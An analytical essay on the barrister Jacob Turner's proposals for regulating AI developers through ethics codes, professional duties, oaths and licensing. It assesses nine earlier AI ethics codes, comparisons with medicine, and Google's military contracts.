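# Jacob Turner on regulating the people who build AI: ethics codes, professional duties and licences

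## Who Jacob Turner is and why he would regulate AI's makers

Jacob Turner is an English barrister who specialises in the law of artificial intelligence (AI). His main work is *Robot Rules: Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in November 2018. Most of the book is about who should pay when AI systems cause harm, whether they could hold rights, and who should write the rules for them. The seventh chapter, "Controlling the Creators", is about the people who design them. Turner argues that the ethics codes for AI developers need practical steps to support them, which might include a uniform system of professional regulation and training. He also proposes a code for members of the public who use AI, modelled on the driving licence.

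In 2015 and 2016, Turner was judicial assistant to Lord Mance, a justice of the UK Supreme Court. Turner recalls in *Robot Rules* (2019) that the book began as a ten-minute speech on how to regulate AI, which he helped Mance prepare for a conference on the future of law. He joined Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, in October 2018. His most prominent AI case since then is *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents*. He was one of the counsel for Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who wanted patents for inventions that he said his AI system had devised. The Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, holding that an inventor must be a human being. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner*, a profile of December 2025, Thaler now wants the patent office to name him as the inventor instead, and Turner is his sole counsel.

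Turner has also advised the UK government on AI law and policy. He sits on two of the Attorney General's panels, the lists of barristers whom the government instructs. He joined the panel for general civil work in September 2025 and the one for public international law in January 2026. In December 2023 he and Tristan Goodman restated the case for an AI profession in the Law Society Gazette. His main publication of 2026 is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which he wrote with five others. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued it on 7 July (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

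### What he counts as AI

Turner needs a definition of AI because he wants to use it in writing law. In *Robot Rules* he draws on the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that people must be able to know and understand the rules that bind them. Turner defines AI as the ability of any non-natural entity "to make choices by an evaluative process". The definition is meant to pick out what is new about the technology from a lawyer's point of view, not to serve every purpose.

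The formula is based on a contrast between automation and autonomy, which Turner explained in a January 2019 talk hosted by Queen's Law, the law faculty of Queen's University in Canada. In an automated process, a human has fixed every step beforehand, so each outcome can be traced to a programmer's choice. An autonomous system has a goal and some internal model of what it is trying to do, and it finds its own way there, so random behaviour alone does not make a system autonomous.

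AlphaGo, the program from the British company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, meets the definition. Turner writes in *Why we need robot rules* that neither onlookers nor the people who had programmed it could make sense of one of its moves, which won it the game some hours afterwards. Car headlights that come on by themselves at night don't meet the definition, because they do what a driver would do using only a light sensor and a simple logic gate. Turner used the headlights to criticize a 2011 Nevada statute, which defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" and so would have covered them. Nevada repealed that definition in 2013.

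A driver-assistance system in the same car that controls only the steering or only the speed can also be AI, Turner notes, if it makes its choices on evaluative principles. Older expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, do not count as AI. A hybrid of hand-written rules and a neural network does count if the network determines the choice.

This definition tests for legal novelty, which does not track danger very well. A spam filter that learns from examples would meet it, but a hand-coded program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits would not. A duty that applied only to makers of AI in Turner's sense would therefore not cover the people who wrote that program. However, the definition names no technique, and the large language models that arrived after 2018 fit it easily. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Legal Statement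 of 2026 has a similar definition, "a technology that is autonomous".

### Rules for makers and rules for machines

If a system finds its own way to a goal, a rule for its designer can govern only how the designer builds, trains and tests it. Turner therefore separates rules for creators, which bind the humans, from rules for creations, which go into the AI system. "Rules for creators are a set of design ethics", he writes (quoted in Dent-Spargo, 2019, *Robot Rules Review*). They work indirectly, because the good or harm comes about through the AI. He calls the humans "AI engineers" rather than "programmers", which might suggest that a person had set each of the machine's decisions.

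In the book's eighth chapter, on rules for creations, Turner lists five candidates: a law requiring AI to identify itself as AI, one requiring it to disclose at least part of its reasoning, laws against bias, limits on the areas where it may operate, and a kill switch for interrupting it safely.

Turner gives two reasons for doubting that the original programmer can always answer for what an AI system does. Some systems can now develop new ones, and the line between designing a system and using it is fading, so that shaping an AI becomes more like training a dog than writing code. A careful maker may therefore release a system that later behaves in ways nobody chose, which is a reason to build some limits into the system as well as regulating its maker. Rules for makers are still needed because an AI system has no legal personality in English law. It cannot pay damages or lose a right to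 practise, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. The two sets of rules also overlap more than the division between them suggests. Somebody has to install a kill switch, for example, so a rule for AI systems will often be written into law as an order to their makers.

Rules of both kinds can apply before anything has gone wrong. Lawyers call this *ex ante* (before the event) regulation, and a driving test is an example. A claim for damages after a crash is an example of *ex post* (after the event) regulation. Turner prefers early rules partly because he has doubts about late ones. When the book came out, he thought no legal framework existed for deciding who was responsible for an AI system's choices. He also thought that test cases were "rarely the best way to create new policy", since the law might then develop haphazardly. He did not think Parliament had solved the problem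 for self-driving cars either. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim and may then claim against someone else, but the Act does not specify who that should be.

The Legal Statement expresses much more confidence in existing law. Turner and his co-authors found "no conceptual reason" why the law of negligence could not apply to harm from AI, and saw no need for a special liability regime. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be, so this is not a retraction. Still, their findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no framework at all.

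A narrower argument for regulating makers survives. According to SCL, the drafters expect careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications often to owe a duty of care. They expect developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other firms build, to be less exposed when someone further down the chain puts the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use. Liability without fault does not generally extend to pure software, and causation may be difficult to prove when a system acts autonomously. On the other hand, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* points out that the more a system can do without human input, the likelier its developer is to be liable. Even so, the rules that apply after harm occurs look weakest against some of the firms whose models are most widely used,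 so duties that apply beforehand would add most there.

### Institutions before rules

Turner wants new rules, but he thinks the institutions that will write them should be designed first. His sixth chapter opens with a section called "Why We Must Design Institutions Before We Can Write Laws", and at Queen's he criticised technology companies and some governments for going straight to lists of principles. He argued that the body that writes the rules needs public legitimacy and enough technical competence to write rules that fit the technology and that it can enforce. He doubts that companies can fill this role, because they often want to avoid government regulation. He would have governments build the institutions together with companies, academics, lawyers and the public.

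His evidence comes from other technologies, and his most ambitious example is genetically modified (GM) crops. In Europe, he said at Queen's, hostile interest groups took over the debate early and persuaded the public and politicians, without scientific evidence, that GM food was dangerous. Europe now grows almost no GM crops apart from one variety of maize in Spain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration set out in the 1970s to educate and involve the public through citizens' juries and consultation panels. He said Americans therefore trusted the rules that followed, and most American maize is now genetically modified. The lesson for AI is that a regulator should win the public's trust first.

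The dates make it doubtful that consultation explains the difference, since the first GM food did not reach American shops until 1994, some two decades after the programme that supposedly prepared the public for it. After years of study and consultation in between, the United States decided in 1986 that it needed no new laws to ensure the safety of such crops, according to ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation* (2022), a paper from a think tank that favours lighter regulation. American regulators went on to judge GM crops by the hazards of familiar products, while European ones treated genetic modification as a new category with its own hazards. If the American case is a success, it supports adapting existing law, the approach Turner rejects for AI.

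Another explanation is politics inside the European approval system. In *Political Influences on Biotechnology-based Innovation for European Agriculture*, Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait followed two GM crops from the company Syngenta through that system. They found that the politics of regulation, with its continuing emphasis on precaution, had unsettled the normal use of evidence in decisions about risk. The comparison does not show that better consultation in earlier decades would have softened those politics, though it might have.

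It is also unclear how far Americans have accepted GM food. Farmers plant it, but Kuzma (2018), in *Regulating Gene Edited Crops*, reports that 46% of US consumers say they actively avoid GM ingredients, that consumers in one study were willing to pay 20% more to avoid them, and that sales of foods with non-GM labels rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. Kuzma supports the weaker half of Turner's argument, that trust is worth having, since research finds that trust in the institutions behind GM organisms is a significant factor in how people see them. But this research does not show that citizens' juries produced that trust, or that trust explains the gap between the two continents.

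Turner's next case, the British regulation of fertility treatment, is stronger. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Parliament legislated in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed clinics and embryo research ever since. Turner discusses the case under the heading "Collaborative Lawmaking". It shows that a country can settle a bitter moral question about a new technology by open inquiry and then hand the daily work to a specialist regulator. It only partly fits his order of work, because Parliament itself wrote the central moral rule, a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days, into the Act that created the Authority. The institution that came before the rule was the committee, which was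 temporary and could only advise. The Authority also supervises a limited number of clinics in one country, which is much easier than supervising everyone who develops AI.

The third case concerns the part that companies should play. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened a "sandbox" in which firms can test new products on real customers, within limits and under supervision, before a full launch. This suits Turner's purposes because the regulator learns about a product while there is still time to shape the rules for it. In his notes on the scheme's performance, he cites the FCA's own report of October 2017, which is early evidence and not independent. Financial firms also want to enter the sandbox because they generally need the regulator's permission to trade. An AI developer in 2018 needed no such permission, so it would have had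 less reason to apply.

Turner also wants international rules for AI. In an interview with The Jewish Chronicle, he compared a world of separate national rules to the Tower of Babel. His model is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, at the height of the Cold War, agreed on a few broad propositions, such as keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, and left the detail for later. Michael Cross, who reviewed the book for the Law Gazette, objected that both powers had their own reasons for presenting space exploration as peaceful science while they carried on covert research in breach of the treaty's principles. He thought Turner's proposal for an international academy to develop and spread expertise in AI law was more realistic.

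Cross opened the book "instinctively hostile" to a new body of regulation for AI, but finished it persuaded that current legal systems are poorly equipped to deal with AI. Dent-Spargo, writing in the Robotics Law Journal, also found the case for new rules convincing, but noted that the book rebuts the rival view, that existing law can adapt step by step, early on and then doesn't return to it. The Legal Statement of 2026, which Turner co-wrote, now sets out much of the case for that view.

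Dent-Spargo also complained that the book could have done with "a few concrete recommendations along the way" and a proper concluding chapter. Turner's view that a trusted institution should write the rules partly answers this, because it gives him a reason not to write them first. The complaint is also less fair to the chapter on creators than to the rest of the book, because Turner proposes specific measures in that chapter, including a Hippocratic oath for AI professionals, a global professional body and AI auditors.

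## The ethics codes Turner reviewed and what became of them

Turner proposes these measures after reviewing nine sets of proposals by other people, dating from 2006 to January 2018. Most are ethics codes, meaning published principles for developers that are not legally binding. One is a request for legislation and another is a plan for technical standards.

Robotics researchers wrote the earliest three codes. In 2006 EURON, a European network of robotics laboratories, held a workshop in Genoa. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) followed, mapping the ethical problems that robots might raise over the next decade. More than 50 people contributed. Veruggio listed 13 principles to follow, including privacy and informed consent, but warned that the document "cannot be a Declaration of Principles", because nobody had authorised the contributors to issue one.

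In September 2010 two British research councils convened a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five rules for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) explains that the group set aside Isaac Asimov's fictional laws because those laws give orders to robots, whereas real rules have to bind the people who design, sell and use robots. The group had Turner's idea of rules for creators eight years before his book. It was firmer than he is about responsibility, and held that a robot is a tool and that some human is always responsible for what it does. The group shared his worry about genetically modified crops, and warned that irresponsible roboticists could leave the whole field unheard in the press, as had happened to GM scientists.

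The French proposals came from CERNA, a commission on research ethics in the digital sciences. *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017) summarises the commission's report of November 2014. The commission gave researchers a list of matters to settle while they design a robot, such as when an operator may take control from the machine. It declined to write new ethical standards because rules based on current moral judgments might soon be obsolete.

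The other six have more powerful sponsors. The Asilomar principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017, which its organisers describe in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the second version of its Ethically Aligned Design in December 2017. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out principles in a magazine article in 2016, and the company revised them in a book in January 2018. The European Parliament's *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017), a resolution of 16 February 2017, makes recommendations to the European Commission on civil law rules for robotics, and its annex contains a code of conduct for engineers. Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, presented principles to a G7 meeting in April 2016, and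 her ministry turned them into draft guidelines. The Chinese government published a white paper on technical standards for AI.

| Proposal | Authors | Addressed to | A characteristic demand | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboethics Roadmap (2006) | Veruggio and more than 50 contributors | Designers, manufacturers and users of robots | Take precautions even before science has fully established a danger | None, though it suggests review by ethics committees |
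| Principles of Robotics (2011) | Boden and colleagues | People who design, sell and use robots | Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot | None, though it floats a register like the one for cars |
| CERNA recommendations (2014) | CERNA, whose members include Grinbaum and colleagues | Researchers and engineers planning or running a project | Build in tools for tracing what the robot did | Consultation of the institution's ethics committee |
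| Asilomar principles (2017) | Participants in the Future of Life Institute's conference | Mainly AI researchers and developers | Make it possible to find out why a system caused harm | None |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 (2017) | IEEE | Mainly technologists | Put human well-being first in design | None in the document; separate standards projects |
| Microsoft's principles (2016 and 2018) | Satya Nadella, then the company | AI developers, above all Microsoft's own | Let humans undo unintended harm | The company's own management |
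| Robotics resolution (2017) | European Parliament | The European Commission; engineers in the annex | Fit robots with an obvious kill switch | None, since the resolution does not bind anyone |
| Japanese principles (2016 and 2017) | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Developers of networked AI | Keep AI systems controllable | None |
| White Paper on Standardization in AI (2018) | A state standards institute, with universities and firms such as Huawei and Tencent | Standards bodies and the industry | Settle who is responsible for harm | None, pending later standards |

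The last column shows few consequences for a developer who ignored the codes. Researchers at the University of Oxford made this point about the Asilomar and British principles, saying that they may serve as general benchmarks but have little effect on people who choose to ignore them. They added that AI is so diverse a field that it may have no professional body to enforce a code with sanctions. CERNA came closest to a working procedure. It asked research institutions to set up ethics committees and told scientists to consult them on controversial questions during a project, but its recommendations did not cover companies selling finished products.

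### How Asilomar reached agreement

The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, began with a long list of published views on how to manage AI. Its staff distilled the list into draft principles and sent them to the people due to attend a conference. There, small groups rewrote the drafts, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed participants on each version and kept only those versions that at least 90% supported. Twenty-three principles met that threshold, and 5,720 people have signed them, by the institute's count.

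The 90% was a share of the attendees, whom the organisers had selected. Turner notes the objection that few participants came from outside the English-speaking world. Part of his evidence is an anonymous remark made to him in January 2018, which is weak support. However, the organisers' own account is consistent with the objection. They quoted nine researchers who had signed the principles, all of whom held posts in the United States, Canada or Australia, although several had grown up elsewhere.

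A high threshold also favours wording that people can accept for opposite reasons. One Asilomar principle, Capability Caution, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might be close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also agreed with it, but took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible. Both men could sign, though they would have funded very different research. SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an essay from the University of Wisconsin, objects that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology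 elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably.

### The demand for explanation

In his January 2019 talk at Queen's Law, Turner showed a chart of what he considered the main codes, with a tick for each subject a code covered. He found a good deal of agreement on substance. Every code covered explanation and transparency, including one that Singapore had released two days earlier.

The codes agree less about transparency than the ticks suggest. In the British rules, transparency means that a robot's "machine nature" should be plain, so that a lonely owner does not mistake a toy's programmed affection for real affection. CERNA wanted engineers to build tracing tools to help experts, operators and users account for a robot's behaviour. Asilomar's principle on failure applies only once a system has caused harm. The Roboethics Roadmap leaves transparency out of its 13 principles and includes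 it only as a condition for putting a code into practice.

The Asilomar principle reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Suppose an engineer building a bank's loan approval model wants to comply. She doesn't know whether every refusal counts as harm or only a mistaken one. Nor does she know who must be able to find the reason. A regulator could work through the training data, but a rejected applicant could not. A list of the factors that weighed most heavily might be enough, or she might have to show what the applicant would need to change. If a simpler model is easier to explain but makes more mistakes, the principle gives her no way to decide how many extra mistakes are acceptable. Under CERNA's version, she would at least know to start at the design stage and to prepare different explanations for different readers, but it allows the explanation to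 be "limited" without specifying how limited.

Safety sounds more technical but has the same problem. Boddington (2017) points out in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that what counts as safe depends on how one describes the robot's task.

A legally binding rule can still be vague. Turner's example at Queen's Law was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which people subject to certain automated decisions must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither the regulation nor any court had defined the phrase. He traced it to a 1995 directive and thought its drafters had in mind programs that follow explicit rules. A neural network reaches its result through numerical weights, which are hard to set out as logic.

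In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice supplied much of the missing definition. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a copy of the algorithm would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling gives the engineer at the bank a usable rule, but it came almost seven years after the GDPR took effect, which supports Turner's complaint that test cases are a poor way to make policy.

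### Company principles and company boards

Turner is hardest on the codes that companies write for themselves. In a talk at Queen's Law, he said technology firms hope to avoid both regulation and a public backlash. He said their principles are so general that they amount to using AI for good and not for bad, and that part of the purpose is "virtue signalling" to the public and to governments. He added that industry self-regulation has often proved unsustainable. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds the charge difficult to dismiss. A company that signs a code with no enforceable obligations gives up nothing, gains in reputation, and gives policymakers a reason to hold off on regulation.

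His main example was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, IBM and other large firms founded in 2016 and which later admitted charities and campaign groups. By 2018 its board had six members from for-profit organisations and six from non-profits. Turner wrote that despite this formal balance "it remains to be seen" whether the Partnership would really challenge the major technology firms. The experience of Access Now, a digital rights group, suggests that it did not. The group resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies. Baidu, whose arrival in 2018 Turner had taken as a sign of China's interest in AI regulation, also left in 2020.

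In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article, Katyal argues for working through companies anyway. American legislators were reluctant to act on biased algorithms, and companies knew far more about their systems than the public did, so she recommended codes of conduct together with published impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Her argument is strongest where no legislation is expected. It doesn't support relying on principles alone, since the impact statements and whistleblower protections exist to expose what a company would prefer to hide.

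Company promises have also become more specific since Turner wrote. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed, and Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company that did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers such commitments a useful minimum but no replacement for regulation.

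Turner's chapter has no separate section on ethics boards, the committees that companies set up to advise on or review their AI work. His doubt about the Partnership also applies to them, because a company can usually dissolve a board that it created. Google did so in 2019. On 26 March it announced an external advisory council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year and consider hard cases under its 2018 AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members included Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the British robotics rules, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met. The dispute was about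 the council's membership, but the council was also weak because it could only give advice.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more authority, because it can delay the release of a model until OpenAI deals with the committee's safety concerns. Since September 2024 it has been made up of OpenAI directors and led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured commitments that preserve the committee's powers, so OpenAI cannot drop it as freely as Google dropped its council. But because its members are OpenAI directors, the company is still reviewing itself.

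### What became of the nine

Two of the nine codes contributed to published technical standards. In 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. One of its clauses drew on the British principles, according to the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) lists that edition as withdrawn in March 2023. Its replacement, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), revises that clause and is still only guidance. The IEEE turned parts of Ethically Aligned Design into several standards, including IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001, on transparency. An engineer can test a product against IEEE 7001, which grades transparency in levels, but no general law requires her to.

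In a note added in 2023 to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) says that the AI principles adopted by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and then by the G20 in 2019 are the five British rules in a slightly different order. The British rules did have an influence, and the two sets overlap on safety, transparency and human responsibility. But the British rules were not copied wholesale. The first one bans designing robots as weapons, except for national security, while the first OECD principle is about inclusive growth and sustainable development.

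CERNA's work passed to a public body. Claude Kirchner, who chaired CERNA from 2018 to 2020, went on to lead a pilot national committee on digital ethics, according to France's bioethics committee (CCNE, 2025). *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (CCNE du Numérique, 2024) announced a permanent successor, which the prime minister created by decree in May 2024. Kirchner now chairs this committee, also known as the CCNEN, which announced its members in September 2025 (CCNEN, 2025). It produces analyses for the authorities and the public. Although its role is advisory, it gives French digital ethics a lasting institution that no company can close.

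Microsoft turned its principles into an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and published a version of it in 2022. The company can enforce the standard on its own staff but can also rewrite it. Japan merged its guidelines into a broader set for business in 2024. In 2025 it passed an AI law that contains no penalties.

The EU and China did adopt binding law, but by other routes. The European Parliament asked for legislation on robots in 2017, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 grew out of a separate Commission proposal made in 2021. China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023. Both sets of rules place duties mainly on businesses that supply or use AI systems, and neither creates a register from which engineers can be struck off.

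The Asilomar principles have not changed. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites them, but a resolution of that kind imposes no duties on developers. The Roboethics Roadmap is no longer a working document, and researchers met in Germany in 2023 to draw up another. The result, IIIA-CSIC's *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, again places responsibility on humans, not machines.

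### What medicine has that AI lacks

Medical ethics is the closest model for a code that does change behaviour. In 2019 Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and that these had converged on a set that closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics. He doubted that they would work as well in AI development, which lacks medicine's common aims and duties to the patient, its professional history, its tested methods for turning principles into practice, and its legal and professional accountability.

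Turner had some evidence about codes in general. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in many workplaces found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. This supports Turner's central claim that the nine codes he reviewed need practical mechanisms to support them.

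Turner's scheme would supply accountability most directly. The ACM or the IEEE can expel a member for misconduct, but the member can go on working, since software engineers in most countries need no licence. A regulator that could strike people off could stop them from practising. Holding individuals accountable would still be difficult, because large teams build AI systems and, as Mittelstadt observes, a fault can rarely be traced to one person.

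The scheme would supply common aims only in part. A doctor starts from the patient's interests, but the engineer at the bank has no equivalent starting point, because her employer wants profitable loans and the applicants want fair treatment. Professional rules could give her a duty to the public that overrides her employer's instructions, but they could not give the employer and the applicants the same aims.

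Legislation can't create a professional history. Medicine's norms developed over centuries, often in response to atrocities, as when Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. An AI regulator would build up a record of decided cases that engineers could learn from, but this would be slow.

Turner's scheme would do least to provide methods for building values into design. Somebody still has to turn a word like "fairness" into a design requirement, and people who understand the word differently will want different systems. The existing methods had mostly been tried in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Compulsory training could spread a good method once one existed.

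Mittelstadt nonetheless supports licensing, at least for developers of high-risk systems, and suggests starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. He thinks it odd that doctors and lawyers need licences but the people who build systems to replace their judgment do not. He also warns that professional ethics can direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses. An engineer may be free to refuse a project, but her employer decides what to build and can usually find someone else to build it.

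## A profession for AI developers: the oath, the duties and who is covered

Turner thinks AI developers should form a profession, with rules that bind all its members. If the same rules bound every engineer, an employer could not get round one engineer's refusal by hiring another. Turner made the case most directly in his 2023 Law Society Gazette article with Goodman, an AI policy specialist and former solicitor.

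They observe that society often regulates the people who do a job when it involves "opaque expertise" and bad work is dangerous. They argue that developing AI is such a job because AI systems now diagnose cancers, decide on benefits applications and identify criminals. The people who design those systems should therefore have to train, obtain a certificate and meet further requirements throughout their careers. In its summary of the article, Fountain Court Chambers adds complexity as another reason for regulation and compares AI developers with lawyers, doctors, accountants and airline pilots.

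### From guilds to an oath

In the book, Turner reaches the same conclusion through history, moving from medieval guilds to modern professions and then to the Hippocratic oath. He cites a 1994 paper on merchant guilds by the economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast. They argued that a ruler who had promised to protect foreign traders could profit by cheating one of them, since losing one trader's business hardly mattered. The ruler stood to lose much more once a guild could make all its members stay away. The guild also had to punish members who broke the boycott, because trading with a boycotted city was especially profitable. An engineer who turns down a project today is in much the same position as the lone trader, whose absence hardly mattered.

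Turner also cites Roberta Dessi and Sheilagh Ogilvie, acknowledging that they do not regard guilds as entirely beneficial. They thought that merchant guilds colluded with rulers at the expense of everyone else. An AI profession could also benefit insiders at others' expense if established companies wrote entry requirements that only their own staff could easily meet.

Microsoft had already raised the idea of an oath for AI developers in its January 2018 book, and that March Oren Etzioni, of the research institute AI2, responded with a draft text. Turner also mentions Joanna Bryson's similar proposal from 2000 for a "Humanoid Agent-Builders League".

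Turner and Goodman write that doctors have sworn for thousands of years to do no harm, and that the oath evolved into a detailed regulatory code. But Ludwig Edelstein, whose 1943 study Turner cites, argued that the oath came from a small Pythagorean group and did not represent Greek doctors in general. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, notes that the oath does not contain the words "first do no harm" and that most medical schools do not require graduates to recite it. The register that Parliament created in 1858, not the oath, made British doctors answerable.

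The researchers and technologists D'Agostino interviewed were divided. John Nosta, a member of a Google health advisory board, called an oath more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, supported the idea, partly because AI developers may never meet the people their work affects most. Doctors see their patients, which suggests that an oath would need to do more to guide conduct in AI than it does in medicine.

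OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a draft from an Oxford group, shows how little a voluntary oath can do alone. People who take it promise to make their work "governable" and to describe it honestly. Signatories of the accompanying letter commit to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession, but they also acknowledge that people vary widely in their freedom to speak out. This does not help an engineer who fears for her job. Turner and Goodman avoid the problem by combining their oath with compulsory training and sanctions.

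### Is the work opaque and dangerous?

Regulating the worker is only one way to deal with opaque and dangerous work. Turner and Goodman say that nobody would want an electrician without safety training to wire their home, but English law regulates the riskier electrical jobs instead of licensing electricians. A registered installer must certify those jobs or an inspector must approve them. Aviation regulators also approve an aircraft together with its software, while most of the programmers need no licence. The danger of AI is therefore a reason to have AI systems checked, but it does not by itself show that the state should regulate the people who build them.

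Turner and Goodman argue that an AI system's design, data and training all shape how it operates, and that any regulatory system ultimately depends on the humans who make those decisions. An inspector who tests only the finished system may not discover that its developers left a group of patients out of the training data. Regulating people makes most sense where much of the risk comes from judgments like this, which are hard to detect afterwards.

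Regulation also extends to professions with lower stakes than surgery. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland, of which 69 must carry insurance against claims for professional failures. They found that all 69 affect people's health, safety or rights. The 69 include heart surgeons, but also letting agents and the assessors who rate the energy efficiency of buildings. If letting agents are covered, there is a good case for also covering the designers of a system that decides benefit claims.

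However, this reasoning applies to only some AI developers. A system that recommends films is as hard for outsiders to understand as one that reads medical scans, but it is far less dangerous. The reasoning therefore supports licensing developers of high-risk systems, as Mittelstadt favours, more strongly than it supports a rule for all developers.

AI is also more opaque than surgery. Professional discipline relies on practitioners being able to judge each other's work, as surgeons usually can even when their patients can't. With a large neural network, nobody may be able to say exactly why it failed. A panel of engineers could still judge whether a colleague had checked her data and tested the system properly, so the professional standard would have to be based on the care she took rather than the results.

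### What a profession adds to a code

An engineer can go through her career without reading any of the nine codes that Turner reviewed. Compulsory training would at least ensure that she and her colleagues had studied the same rules, which would make it easier for her to object. Turner and Goodman point out that the legal profession encourages even its most junior members to question their superiors, and they want AI developers to have the same habit.

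The larger change would be a duty that can override an employer's order. Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues compare AI developers to in-house solicitors. The company pays such a solicitor's salary and is in effect her only client, but if its interests conflict with her regulator's principles, the principles that protect the wider public come first. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) write in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* that an engineer who wants to expose unethical practices at work now has "very few options". They argue that she would be more secure if the company needed a certificate from an accredited professional like her to call its product trustworthy. The company's need for her signature would give her bargaining power.

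Medicine also shows how such duties fail. Turner cites works on Nazi and Soviet doctors. From 1971, Soviet doctors swore to follow communist morality and to remember their responsibility to the Soviet state. D'Agostino gives an American example, the syphilis study that the US Public Health Service began with the Tuskegee Institute in 1932. Its researchers withheld available treatment from Black men and did not obtain their informed consent. In all three countries the state directed the doctors or wrote their rules, so professional duties may be least reliable when the government is the customer.

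### Google and the Pentagon

The best-known revolt by AI developers was over work for a government, and it succeeded even though they did not belong to a formal profession. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, with technology from Google. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published AI principles for the company. Turner cites both the letter and the principles.

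The principles fell short of what the staff had asked for. According to Data Center Dynamics, Pichai ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. These limits might still have allowed a tool for sorting drone footage.

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a letter published by his office that Google's new commitment to pursue AI "responsibly" was vague.

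A larger military contract followed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US government named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with technology workers, says Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose. It excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where appropriate human oversight is missing.

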